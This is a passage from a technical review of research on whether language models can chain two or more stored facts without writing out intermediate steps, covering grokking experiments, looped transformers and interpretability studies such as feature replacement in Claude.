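The failures show that a model able to recall two facts can't always combine them without writing out the steps. Llama could recall whom Russ had married and where Hay was born, and could combine the two facts when it wrote out the steps, but its immediate answers were no better than guesses. People who learned arbitrary pairs of objects combined them about 90% of the time, though they had fewer pairs to learn and only two answers to choose from.

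The results are also weak evidence about the strongest current models. GPT-4o was the most capable model that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned, and it also failed most natural questions with a year as the middle item. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra do far better on natural chains. In a reading list, Evans recommends starting with recent work on multi-hop questions because it notably updated earlier findings.

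Even if models couldn't chain new facts at all, that would prove little about the laptop question. Balesni and colleagues, like Shi, trace the problem to passing the result of one lookup to the next, which the laptop question doesn't require.

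## Models trained from scratch under controlled conditions

Fine-tuning experiments start with a model whose pretraining data nobody has fully inspected. The model may fail because of the way fine-tuning stores facts, or succeed because it draws on something from pretraining. Researchers can rule out both explanations by training a small model from scratch on facts about an invented world, choosing which facts appear only alone and which also appear in combination. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and most have learned no ordinary language. Experiments on them show what a transformer can learn from known data, which may differ from what a large model has learned from web text.

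### The standard set-up

Most of these studies follow *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each linking it to another entity chosen at random, which gives 40,000 atomic facts. Every entity and relation is a single made-up symbol, so names give no clue to the answers. For example, if relation r7 links e12 to e305, and r40 links e305 to e981, the two-hop question consists of e12, r7 and r40. The answer is e981, and e305 is called the bridge entity.

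The model, an eight-layer transformer, trains on all 40,000 facts. Wang and colleagues build two-hop examples from only 95% of them, called *practised facts* below, and keep the other 5% as isolated facts. Each two-hop example gives the question and the answer but never the bridge entity. In one version, the model trains on 273,600 two-hop examples, or 7.2 per practised fact, and the researchers hold back other combinations for testing. Because the links are random, word association helps very little with combinations the model hasn't trained on.

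### Delayed generalisation

Wang and colleagues' model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 steps (weight updates), but by then it had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of practised facts. The researchers kept training it on the same examples, and its accuracy on the new combinations rose to almost 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this long delay between fitting the training data and handling new cases *grokking*.

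The likely explanation is that two solutions fit the training data, and the model first learns the one that requires more storage. That solution memorises the answer to every two-hop example, which means storing 38,000 practised facts and 273,600 answers. The other stores the facts and looks up two in a row, which takes at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 items. Training includes a mild penalty on large weights, which gradually shifts the model towards the solution that stores less.

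Two results support this account. The change came sooner with a stronger penalty and with more two-hop examples per fact. With 18 examples per fact, the model scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding facts and examples in the same proportion did not change the delay, as we would expect if the delay depends on the relative penalty for memorising.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same order inside a model of this kind. Early in training, the correct answer became probable in the upper layers while the bridge entity was still barely detectable, so the model was recalling answers. Later in training, the bridge entity appeared before the answer. The mice in Barron and colleagues' experiment may have changed in the opposite order, from chaining to a direct link.

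### Which of the two facts is isolated

Wang and colleagues also tested combinations of two isolated facts, and accuracy stayed at zero through 2 million training steps. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) divided the test questions into four sets, according to whether each hop uses a practised or an isolated fact, to find out which fact causes the failures. Zhang and colleagues used the same four sets and trained for 3.5 million steps.

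| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after 3.5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | About 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

The model correctly answered direct questions about the isolated facts. If it had learned that Dallas is in Texas only as an isolated fact, but had been trained to use the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, it could usually still name the capital of the state Dallas is in. It would almost always fail if the isolated fact were instead that Austin is the capital of Texas.

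To use a fact as the second hop, a model also needs training examples in which that fact comes second. Ye and colleagues removed every two-hop training example in which certain facts came second. The model could no longer use those facts as second hops, although they still appeared as first hops in training. The more often a fact came second in training, the earlier the model learned to use it.

Ye and colleagues attribute success with an isolated first fact to practised facts that lead to the same bridge entity. For example, the model has learned to use Texas as a middle step from Houston and El Paso, and its internal state after reading about Dallas gradually comes to resemble its states after reading about those cities. This limits how far the success generalises, because an entity that was never the middle step in a two-hop example would lack this support.

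Ye and colleagues also trained a model on two-hop examples alone, without showing it any fact on its own. It still learned to answer new combinations, though it took longer. A model's ability to combine facts therefore doesn't prove that it learned them as separate statements.

### Why an isolated second fact fails

In these eight-layer models, the two lookups happen at different depths. For the question made of e12, r7 and r40, the lower layers combine e12 with r7 to form the bridge entity, e305, by about layer 5. The model holds this result at the position of r7. Layers 6 to 8 then move it to the position of r40 and find e981.

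When the model is instead asked directly about the second fact, with e305 and r40 as input, the lower layers find e981, and layers 6 to 8 only have to turn it into output. Training on an isolated fact therefore never requires the upper layers to look it up. According to Wang and colleagues, the upper layers store a second copy of only those facts that served as second hops in training. When a two-hop question needs an isolated fact as its second hop, the model finds the right bridge entity, but its upper layers have no copy of the fact needed to complete the answer.

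Several interventions support this account. Zhang and colleagues used patching to test whether the model depends on its layer 5 state. They replaced the state for the bridge entity, such as e305, with one recorded while the model was answering a different, direct question whose answer was that same entity. If the model treats both states as the same entity, it should still reach e981. Early in training it usually didn't. The success rate then rose with accuracy on new combinations, first for states from practised facts and later for states from isolated ones. Replacing the state with random noise made the answer wrong, which confirms that the model was using that state.

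When Ye and colleagues moved a bridge entity into a different question, a model that had learned to chain often gave the answer that results from applying the new question's second relation to the inserted entity. This is hard to explain if the model has only memorised whole questions.

To find out what the upper layers do, Zhang and colleagues next fitted a linear map from the state at layer 5 to the final state. The map was almost exact for direct questions, as we would expect if the upper layers only convert a result into output, but it fitted much worse for two-hop questions. When they blocked the upper layers from bringing in information from the earlier position, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-hop questions but hardly fell on direct ones. Blocking the lower layers had the opposite effect.

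In the most convincing test, Zhang and colleagues repaired the suspected fault by training only layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts, presenting each fact as a pair of internal states instead of the usual symbols. They interleaved this with ordinary training to preserve what the model could already do, and never showed it a two-hop example that used an isolated fact. After 7,750 steps, accuracy had risen substantially on both sets of questions where it had been near zero.

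Being able to decode the bridge entity from a model's layers is weaker evidence of chaining than any of these interventions. Ye and colleagues could decode the correct bridge entity from layer 5 in 92% of cases while the model was still only memorising. After the model had learned to combine practised facts, they could decode the bridge entity from isolated first facts in at least 81% of cases, but the model still failed the questions that started from those facts.

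The same mechanism would explain why OLMo 7B could use a new fact well as a second hop only when Feng and colleagues let its last layers change. OLMo was trained on ordinary text, so the division between lower and upper layers doesn't seem to be limited to tiny models and invented symbols.

### Comparing two isolated facts

The laptop question requires looking up two dates independently. Wang and colleagues trained a model on a task with the same structure. They gave each of 1,000 entities one of 20 ordered values for each of 20 attributes, such as age. The model learned all the values, but practised comparing entities using only 90% of them. They then tested it on comparisons using the other 10%, which it had seen only as individual facts.

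After the usual long delay, the model could do this too. Its lower layers retrieved both values at the same time, and its upper layers compared them. The comparison depended only on the order of 20 values, which training had covered thoroughly, and not on facts about particular entities. Isolated facts were therefore no harder to use than practised ones.

This is the best evidence from controlled training that a transformer with practice in comparing other dates could answer the laptop question by chaining, even if it had learned both dates as isolated facts. The match is not exact, because the model always compared the same attribute of two entities, whereas the laptop question compares a year of death with a year of invention and then applies a rule about what people can use.

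In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left some entities' values out of the training data and included only comparisons between those entities and others. The model compared pairs of these entities with 99.3% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%. It had inferred most of the missing values and stored them. Part of the inference therefore took place during training, as it did when models identified the code-named city from its distances to other places.

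### What longer chains cost

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions models need to learn longer chains. They trained models from scratch on simple sentences about who is whose instructor or teacher, and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" They increased the number of training questions until the model answered more than 80% of new ones correctly. The table shows the smallest number they tried that worked.

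| Invented world | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 10 relations | 4,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 500 people, 20 relations | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

In the larger world, each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions the model needed by ten. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which fits the figures, though they tested only three lengths and increased the number of questions in large jumps. The model doesn't have to see every possible question, since the two million it needed for four hops are an eighth of the 16 million possible four-hop questions in that world.

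Models need many training questions mainly because relations can be combined in many ways. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains. Starting with short chains and adding longer ones later also considerably reduced the number of questions needed, but that number still grew with chain length.

Chaining more facts also requires more layers. In the model that had learned four-hop questions, each intermediate person appeared in a deeper layer than the one before. Yao and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of layers such a step-by-step lookup needs, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of hops. This fits the steep drop in Gemini 3 Pro's scores at three and four hops.

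All of these requirements are for the easier case. The test questions were new, but they were drawn at random from the same pool as the training questions, so the model had generally practised their facts in other combinations.

### A two-hop question after ordinary pretraining

Ordinary text may contain too little of this practice. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* describes 64 models that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of web text. They had between 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Sixteen were transformers, and the others used designs that need less computation and process text with a fixed amount of memory.

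Allen-Zhu gave the models about the simplest two-hop question possible. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then matches each of them with a new person born in the same year. The model has to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the new people. Choosing randomly among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters clearly beat guessing, with about 50% correct. If they guessed whenever they couldn't solve a question, they solved about a quarter of the questions. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu inserted 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. Every model scored at least 99% when the prompt contained no unrelated text and stated the person's birth year directly, so the difficulty lay in the extra step of inferring the birth year.

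Unlike the failure in Zhang and colleagues' models, this one can't come from facts stored at the wrong depth, because the facts were in the prompt, where every layer can reach them. Allen-Zhu thinks web text gives models too little practice and recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. Earlier experiments in the series support this, since transformers with under 100 million parameters quickly learned to follow several links when their training data was designed to teach it.

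The models also had no training after pretraining, and they learned from much less data than commercial models do. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten links given in its prompt shows that the limit doesn't hold for the largest models. Allen-Zhu's result is better evidence of how late the ability emerges than of whether it emerges at all.

### Teaching the model that a bridge entity is one thing

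In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, models were trained on extra examples mapping each bridge entity to itself, but on no two-hop examples. With one relation for each hop, several modern transformer designs answered almost every two-hop question correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose to nine. When the researchers kept the extra examples for only some bridge entities, accuracy closely followed the share of entities that had them.

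However, the models probably weren't chaining. The researchers also trained a model too simple to take two steps. In this model, each symbol in the question adds a fixed score to every possible answer, and the model picks the answer with the highest total. It also answered the two-hop questions, and its accuracy fell along with that of a standard GPT-2 transformer as the number of relations grew.

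The Dallas question shows how a model can succeed without working out Texas while it is answering. Training on the extra examples makes the symbol for Texas raise the score of Texas as an answer, and training on the second fact, that Austin is the capital of Texas, makes it raise the score of Austin. The first fact, that Dallas is in Texas, makes the symbol for Dallas raise the score of Texas too. Because training favours weights that reuse one pattern where possible, the symbol for Dallas takes on the whole pattern for Texas, including the higher score for Austin. The word "capital" then raises the scores of cities above those of states, so Austin gets the highest score.

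A model that joins two facts during training has learned both and can answer a question about a combination that did not appear in its training data, so it would pass most tests for chaining. People may similarly merge two memories while they are learning. Only a test of whether the model uses the intermediate result when it answers can distinguish joining facts during training from chaining them at the time of the question.

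### Changing how training presents the facts

If training has never required the upper layers to look up an isolated fact, examples that do require it might teach them to. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) showed their model every fact a second time, adding a meaningless placeholder that moved the fact to the position of the second hop in a two-hop question. They kept the architecture the same and still left isolated facts out of all two-hop examples. In a world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually combined isolated facts as accurately as facts that had appeared in two-hop examples.

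When Venuto and Venuto moved only the isolated facts into the new format, and not the practised ones, the model failed on the isolated facts as before. It also failed on both kinds of fact when they removed the two-hop examples. They suggest that the model learns from the two-hop examples how to use the practised facts, and that the shared format extends this to the isolated ones. Examples that map bridge entities to themselves didn't help in this world when used in place of the two-hop examples, which fits the decline with more relations.

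The placeholder works because every question in this world has the same three-symbol form. In natural text, a second hop can come anywhere in a sentence, and Venuto and Venuto acknowledge that their format may not transfer directly. Text that mentions Texas in enough positions and contexts might have a similar effect, but their experiment doesn't test that.

A direct way to help models combine isolated facts is to add two-hop examples that contain them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, did this with models that use each layer more than once. When they added examples with these facts in both positions, the models learned to combine them within 300,000 steps, and the bridge entity was readable in the middle layers whenever the answer was correct. When they added examples with the facts only in second position, the models also became accurate after a delay, but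 the correct bridge entity did not appear.

He and colleagues call the second outcome fake grokking. Its scores alone looked like those of real grokking. Failing to read a bridge entity inside a model doesn't prove that the model forms none, because in Ye and colleagues' experiments, whether the entity could be read was a poor guide to whether the model used it. But the fake-grokking models were also worse at reasoning with facts they learned later, which suggests that they had found another way to reach the answers.

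### Looped transformers

A looped transformer avoids the storage problem by reusing the same layers. After the first pass has found Texas, the second pass returns to the lower layers, where the model has stored the capital of Texas, so the model doesn't need a second copy of the fact.

Zhang and colleagues built such a model by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. They also tested looped models on facts from Wikidata written in ordinary language. The table shows the accuracy of the versions based on GPT-2.

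| First fact | Second fact | Invented symbols (%) | Natural-language facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Practised | 97 | 98 |
| Practised | Isolated | 97 | 79 |
| Isolated | Isolated | 84 | 66 |

The standard model with invented symbols had scored near zero in the bottom two rows. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues report lower scores for a looped model, about 80% with only the first fact isolated and 60% with both. They also find that looped models with more layers do better. A looped model based on Llama scored 54% on two isolated facts with symbols and 62% with natural language. The improvement is large in every version, but its size varies widely.

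Sharing weights also makes the model represent an entity similarly whether it computes the entity or reads its symbol. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's state for a bridge entity it had computed with its state when reading that entity's symbol, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction and 0 means unrelated. The looped model scored 0.81 and the standard one about 0. Balesni and colleagues suspected that their fine-tuned models failed because these two representations didn't match.

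Reusing layers helps a looped model combine isolated facts, and the benefit doesn't come only from the extra computation. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a four-layer model. With one pass through its layers, the model never combined two isolated facts. With two passes it learned to do so in about 7,000 rounds of training, and with four passes in about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two passes through four layers, failed however long it trained.

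These models learned in three stages. They first memorised the training examples, which took around 100 rounds of training. They then learned to make new combinations of facts they had practised combining. They could combine facts they had seen only in isolation once they were almost perfect at the second stage, but not before.

Kohli and colleagues also found that looped models could follow chains longer than any in their training if they made more passes when answering. Too many passes made the answers worse, which limited how long a chain they could follow.

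Looping has not produced a general rule that models can apply to facts they learn later. He and colleagues took looped models that could combine isolated facts and taught them 2,000 new ones, along with some old facts and their combinations. The models could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the right bridge entity but usually failed to complete that hop. To do so, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts.

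### Training on every word instead of only the answer

Most of the models above learned to predict only the answer to each question, whereas language models learn to predict every word. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (November 2026) asked whether models trained to predict every word can still combine isolated facts.

They wrote the facts of two invented worlds as short sentences and gave two-hop examples for only one of the worlds. The test questions were about the other world, so no example had used their bridge entities as bridges. This test is stricter than Wang and colleagues', in which an isolated fact can involve an entity that serves as a bridge elsewhere. Its bridge entities are closer to Hay, the invented spouse in Balesni and colleagues' experiment.

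An ordinary looped transformer got at most 1.2% of these questions right, even when trained to predict only the answers. It trained on only two two-hop examples for each practised fact, compared with about seven in the experiments where looping worked. Doubling that number didn't help, but a larger increase might have.

Zhang and Chen therefore designed a family of looped models called Baton. Between the two passes, Baton converts its best guess at the bridge entity into the form that entity would have if the model had read its name, then feeds it into the second pass. Two of the three versions answered almost all the questions correctly when trained only on answers. To check whether the form mattered, the researchers had one of these versions feed its raw internal state into the second pass instead. It still identified the bridge entity at least 99.9% of the time but answered no more than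 3% of the questions correctly.

Training a model to predict every word conflicts with chaining. A two-hop sentence in this language describes the bridge entity without naming it, as "Dallas's state's capital is Austin" describes Texas. To chain, the model needs to work out Texas partway through the sentence, at the same point where it has to predict the next word, "capital". One version of Baton, which formed the bridge entity at that point, scored 98–100% when trained only on answers but never more than 1% when trained on every word.

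The other successful version computes the bridge entity in a separate stream that has no word to predict. It stayed at about 99% when trained on answers alone. When it was trained on every word, its average score across six runs peaked at 78%, then fell to 49% by the end, with final scores ranging from 14% to 86%.

As its accuracy on the two-hop test questions declined, the model still answered every direct question about the facts correctly. In nearly all runs, it also still found the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the test questions. Supplying the correct entity raised accuracy by at most 18 points, so the second hop must have deteriorated. In a version of the training that replaced unpredictable next words with ideal probabilities, the decline disappeared once the researchers stopped training the model to predict the words before the answer in two-hop sentences. They don't know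 how predicting those words damages the second hop.

Models trained on every token can still learn to chain facts. Yao and colleagues also trained their models this way, and the models learned chains of up to four practised facts. Zhang and Chen's result concerns isolated facts in very small models with a single sentence pattern. Even so, it means that the successes of looped models trained only on answers may not carry over to ordinary language models.

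### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, traces the idea to an article that the news outlet The Information published about two days before Astra's release in September 2026, citing inside information. Raschka also describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly available looped model that runs text through the same 22 layers twice.

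In the closest thing to an official statement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Such a model could be a looped transformer that makes two passes through a stack as deep as GPT-4's, or an ordinary transformer with up to twice as many layers. Raschka considers looping highly likely but thinks Astra's abilities owe more to better training methods and data.

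Given Pachocki's figure, depth alone probably doesn't explain why Astra can often complete five steps without writing them out, when GPT-4 seldom completed two. Looping could help by letting later steps use facts stored in the lower layers. Training data with more practice in combining facts could also help. Astra's scores fit either explanation.

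## What the inside of a model shows while it answers

Astra's scores can't show whether it works out each intermediate result. Researchers with access to a model's internal state can look for those results directly, and several groups have done this in large models trained on ordinary text.

### Reading a result and testing whether it matters

If a researcher finds "Texas" in the middle layers of a model answering the Dallas question, the model may be using Texas to find Austin. Or it may represent Texas just because Dallas is a Texan city, and reach Austin by association. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this second possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

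Researchers tell the two apart by changing the intermediate result and leaving everything else as it was. Removing Texas is a weak test because a wrong answer may only mean that the removal damaged the model. Replacing Texas with California is a better test because a model that uses the intermediate result should then answer Sacramento, an answer it would otherwise be unlikely to give.

The simplest tool for reading an internal state is the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. After a transformer's last layer, a fixed conversion turns the list of numbers for a token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's next token comes from those with high scores. The logit lens applies this conversion to the list at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. If "Texas" scores near the top, the state at that layer already resembles one that would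 make the model say "Texas".

The logit lens works well in the last few layers. Earlier layers often hold information in a form that doesn't suit the final conversion, so failing to find Texas there doesn't show that it is absent.

### A bridge entity that arrives too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) searched for bridge entities in six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 32 to 80 layers. A typical prompt was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped a question if the model still answered correctly when the prompt left out the song title or the words "the performer of".

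They read the models' states with Patchscopes. They copied the state at the word "Imagine" into a different prompt, where it replaced the final name in a list of names with short descriptions. If the model then continued with John Lennon, they counted him as present in the state. This method can detect things that the logit lens misses in early layers. However, the copied state passes through further layers before the model writes anything, so the method may also pick up what the model can still work out from the state, in addition to what the state already contains.

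When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity was readable at the end of the first hop in 46–75% of cases, depending on the model. The final answer was readable at the last word of the prompt in 71–86% of cases. On average, the answer first appeared in a later layer than the bridge entity, as expected if the models were chaining.

But when a model could recall each fact and still got the combined question wrong, the bridge entity was readable almost as often, in 41–78% of cases. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model often finds the bridge entity too late, so the second hop has to happen in upper layers, which may not hold the second fact. Researchers found the same weakness in models trained from scratch on invented facts.

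The timing only modestly supports this explanation. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 on average when the model succeeded and around layer 12 when it failed. In the other models, the difference was about two layers at most, and in two of them the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with *back-patching*. They copied a state from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same word of the same prompt, and let the model continue from there. The copied state then passes through the lower layers again, where the model can use the facts stored there, much as in a looped transformer. For 32–66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer.

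That range is the best result the researchers could find when they already knew the answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers, so some of the successes may be luck. The experiment supports the idea that the models ran out of suitable layers, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on Lennon in particular, because the researchers didn't replace him with another performer.

### Replacing Texas with California

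Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) carried out this kind of replacement on the Dallas question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin".

The researchers considered individual neurons too hard to interpret, so they trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model. This network has 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features strengthened which others as the model processed the prompt, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

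Lindsey and colleagues found two steps in the resulting diagram. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital city. Together, the two groups made "Austin" a more likely answer. The diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. They conclude that the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut on this question. Chaining and word association can therefore both contribute to the same answer.

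A diagram of the imitation network may not describe the real model, so the researchers suppressed features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude named the capitals of other states instead. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

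For the replacement, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states could also change the answer, though some of these replacements needed a stronger intervention.

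Replacing Texas with California is more informative than suppressing Dallas, because both routes start from Dallas. The prompt still mentioned Dallas after the replacement, so the direct link should still have favoured Austin. The route through the state evidently outweighed it. However, the researchers pushed features well outside their normal range, so the result doesn't show how much each route contributes without intervention.

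The Dallas experiment also doesn't show how common this mechanism is. It tests a single question, and Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from cases where their method worked. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment is still good evidence that a commercial model can chain two facts without writing out the steps.

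### The animal that spins webs

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, tested many more questions. It introduced a new reading tool, the *Jacobian lens*, and used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens assumes that a pattern of numbers means the same thing in every layer. The Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change in the state at one layer affects the model's final state, at the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand texts, so the result reflects what a pattern generally leads the model to say rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

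Write h for the state at some layer, h_final for the state after the last layer, and W for the fixed conversion into word scores. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens computes

scores = W J h, where J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

The derivative ∂h_final/∂h measures how much a slight change in each number of the earlier state changes each number in the final state. Without J, the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens. For each token, the Jacobian lens gives a pattern that makes the model more likely to say that token at some point. Gurnee and colleagues use *J-space* to mean the part of a state that a few of these patterns can account for. J-space makes up at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal states.

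The main example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns at every token of the prompt, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. Claude's top answer became "6", the number of legs on an ant.

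Claude's training data surely includes many statements that spiders have eight legs and spin webs, so its original answer could come from memory or association. The new answer is harder to explain that way, because hardly any text describes a web-spinning animal with six legs. The model seems to have looked up the number of legs for whichever animal the researchers supplied.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

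Gurnee and colleagues tested whether exchanging spider for ant changes the answer only because the "spider" pattern already contains some of the pattern for "8". In that case, the exchange would insert part of the answer "6" directly, with no second lookup, and should take effect at the same depth as exchanging the answer itself. They tried both exchanges at different depths, and exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model goes on to use it to find the answer. The result also counts against the idea that Claude had merged the two facts completely during training, as the models trained on identity examples seem to have done.

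The researchers also checked whether the result depended on their own lens. For each of 90 two-hop questions, they represented the intermediate concept differently, averaging the model's states over various prompts that implied it. They split this average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then swapped each part separately. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, although that part typically made up only 10–15% of the variation. Swapping the part outside did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the J-space. Most of what a model represents about an intermediate concept therefore seems to matter little for the second step, so a tool that detects the concept may be detecting the part that the model doesn't use.

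### One representation with several uses

Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to testing Martin Davies's requirement that one internal component account for all the answers that share a pattern. They took several prompts about France, asking for its capital, main language and continent, among other things, and made the same exchange of France for China in each. Claude then gave China's capital, language and continent. If the model had memorised a separate answer to every question about France, we would not expect the same exchange to change all of them.

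The wider results were less consistent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the intervention was twice as strong. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. When an exchange failed, the original concept tended to be only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may handle small numbers elsewhere or represent them in a form the lens doesn't capture well.

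Another experiment shows that finding a concept in a model's internal state doesn't establish that its answer depends on that concept. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the lens found the name of the language about equally often in every task, but only some of the answers depended on it.

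### What remains when the J-space is suppressed

Exchanging one concept tests one question at a time. To see which abilities depend on the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was already likely to say next, because removing those would have blocked the answer as well as the reasoning behind it.

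When the intervention covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. But Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at judging whether a text was positive or negative, finding answers in a passage and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It also continued ordinary text much as before in most places, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop on the two-hop questions.

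The evidence on simple recall is mixed. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space, and the results on multiple-choice questions fit this. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, it scored well below the intact Haiku 4.5. Trivia questions often describe a person or thing without naming it, so some may need an intermediate step. Producing a fact may also depend more on the J-space than recognising one does. Performance also fell on summarising, translating and completing analogies, so the damage wasn't limited to chaining.

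Suppression hurt Claude's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because once the model has written down an intermediate result, it no longer has to keep that result in its internal state.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) interpret these findings using their *global workspace* theory, in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many of its specialised processes at once. Loops of activity in the brain can keep this information active while a person works through a series of steps. An ordinary transformer has no such loops while it processes a token, but Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers could take their place, since the layers carry out steps in series. Writing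 text adds a real loop, because the model reads each word it has written before producing the next.

Opus 4.5 worked in sequential steps when Gurnee and colleagues gave it the calculation "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires reaching 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers became more prominent together in the early part of the J-space, but 21 reached the top first, about 71% of the way through the layers. The number 42 followed about 8% further on, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers confirmed this order by patching states at those depths. The result fits the earlier evidence that models run out of layers on longer chains.

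Anthropic studied its own models, whose internal states outsiders can't inspect. But Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, reproduced some of the findings on a model that anyone can download. His account appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

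### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model works through a chain layer by layer, each bridge entity should become readable before the answer that depends on it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this order does not always hold on longer chains. They studied two small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on MQuAKE questions with two, three or four hops. They used Patchscopes, as Biran and colleagues had, and for this analysis included only questions where the model got the combined question and every separate fact right.

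The table shows the average layer at which each item could first be read from Llama 3 8B's states. These averages include noisy readings that the researchers later filtered out. They looked for the first bridge entity at the end of the name that the question starts from, and for the answer at the last word of the question.

| Hops in the question | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
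| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as chaining predicts. In four-hop questions, the answer became readable before even the first bridge entity. GPT-J's averages don't show such a complete reversal, since on four-hop questions the first bridge entity appeared around layer 5 and the answer around layer 9. But GPT-J answered only 42 of those questions correctly. Liu and colleagues report that reversals in individual questions became more common as the number of hops increased.

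Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the model can start one hop before finishing the previous one. Early layers recall many items that the question makes likely, which can include the answer, and later layers select from them. By the last word, the model can use the whole question to recall likely answers, even if no bridge entity is readable yet. Liu and colleagues compare the early answer to an intuition that can influence the final choice. On this account, the step-by-step sequence that other researchers found in two-hop questions is only the most likely of several paths.

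This resembles word association and is a plausible way to answer many long questions. A chain that ends with a country's capital or continent has only a few common answers, and a model may be able to guess the answer from the question's wording alone.

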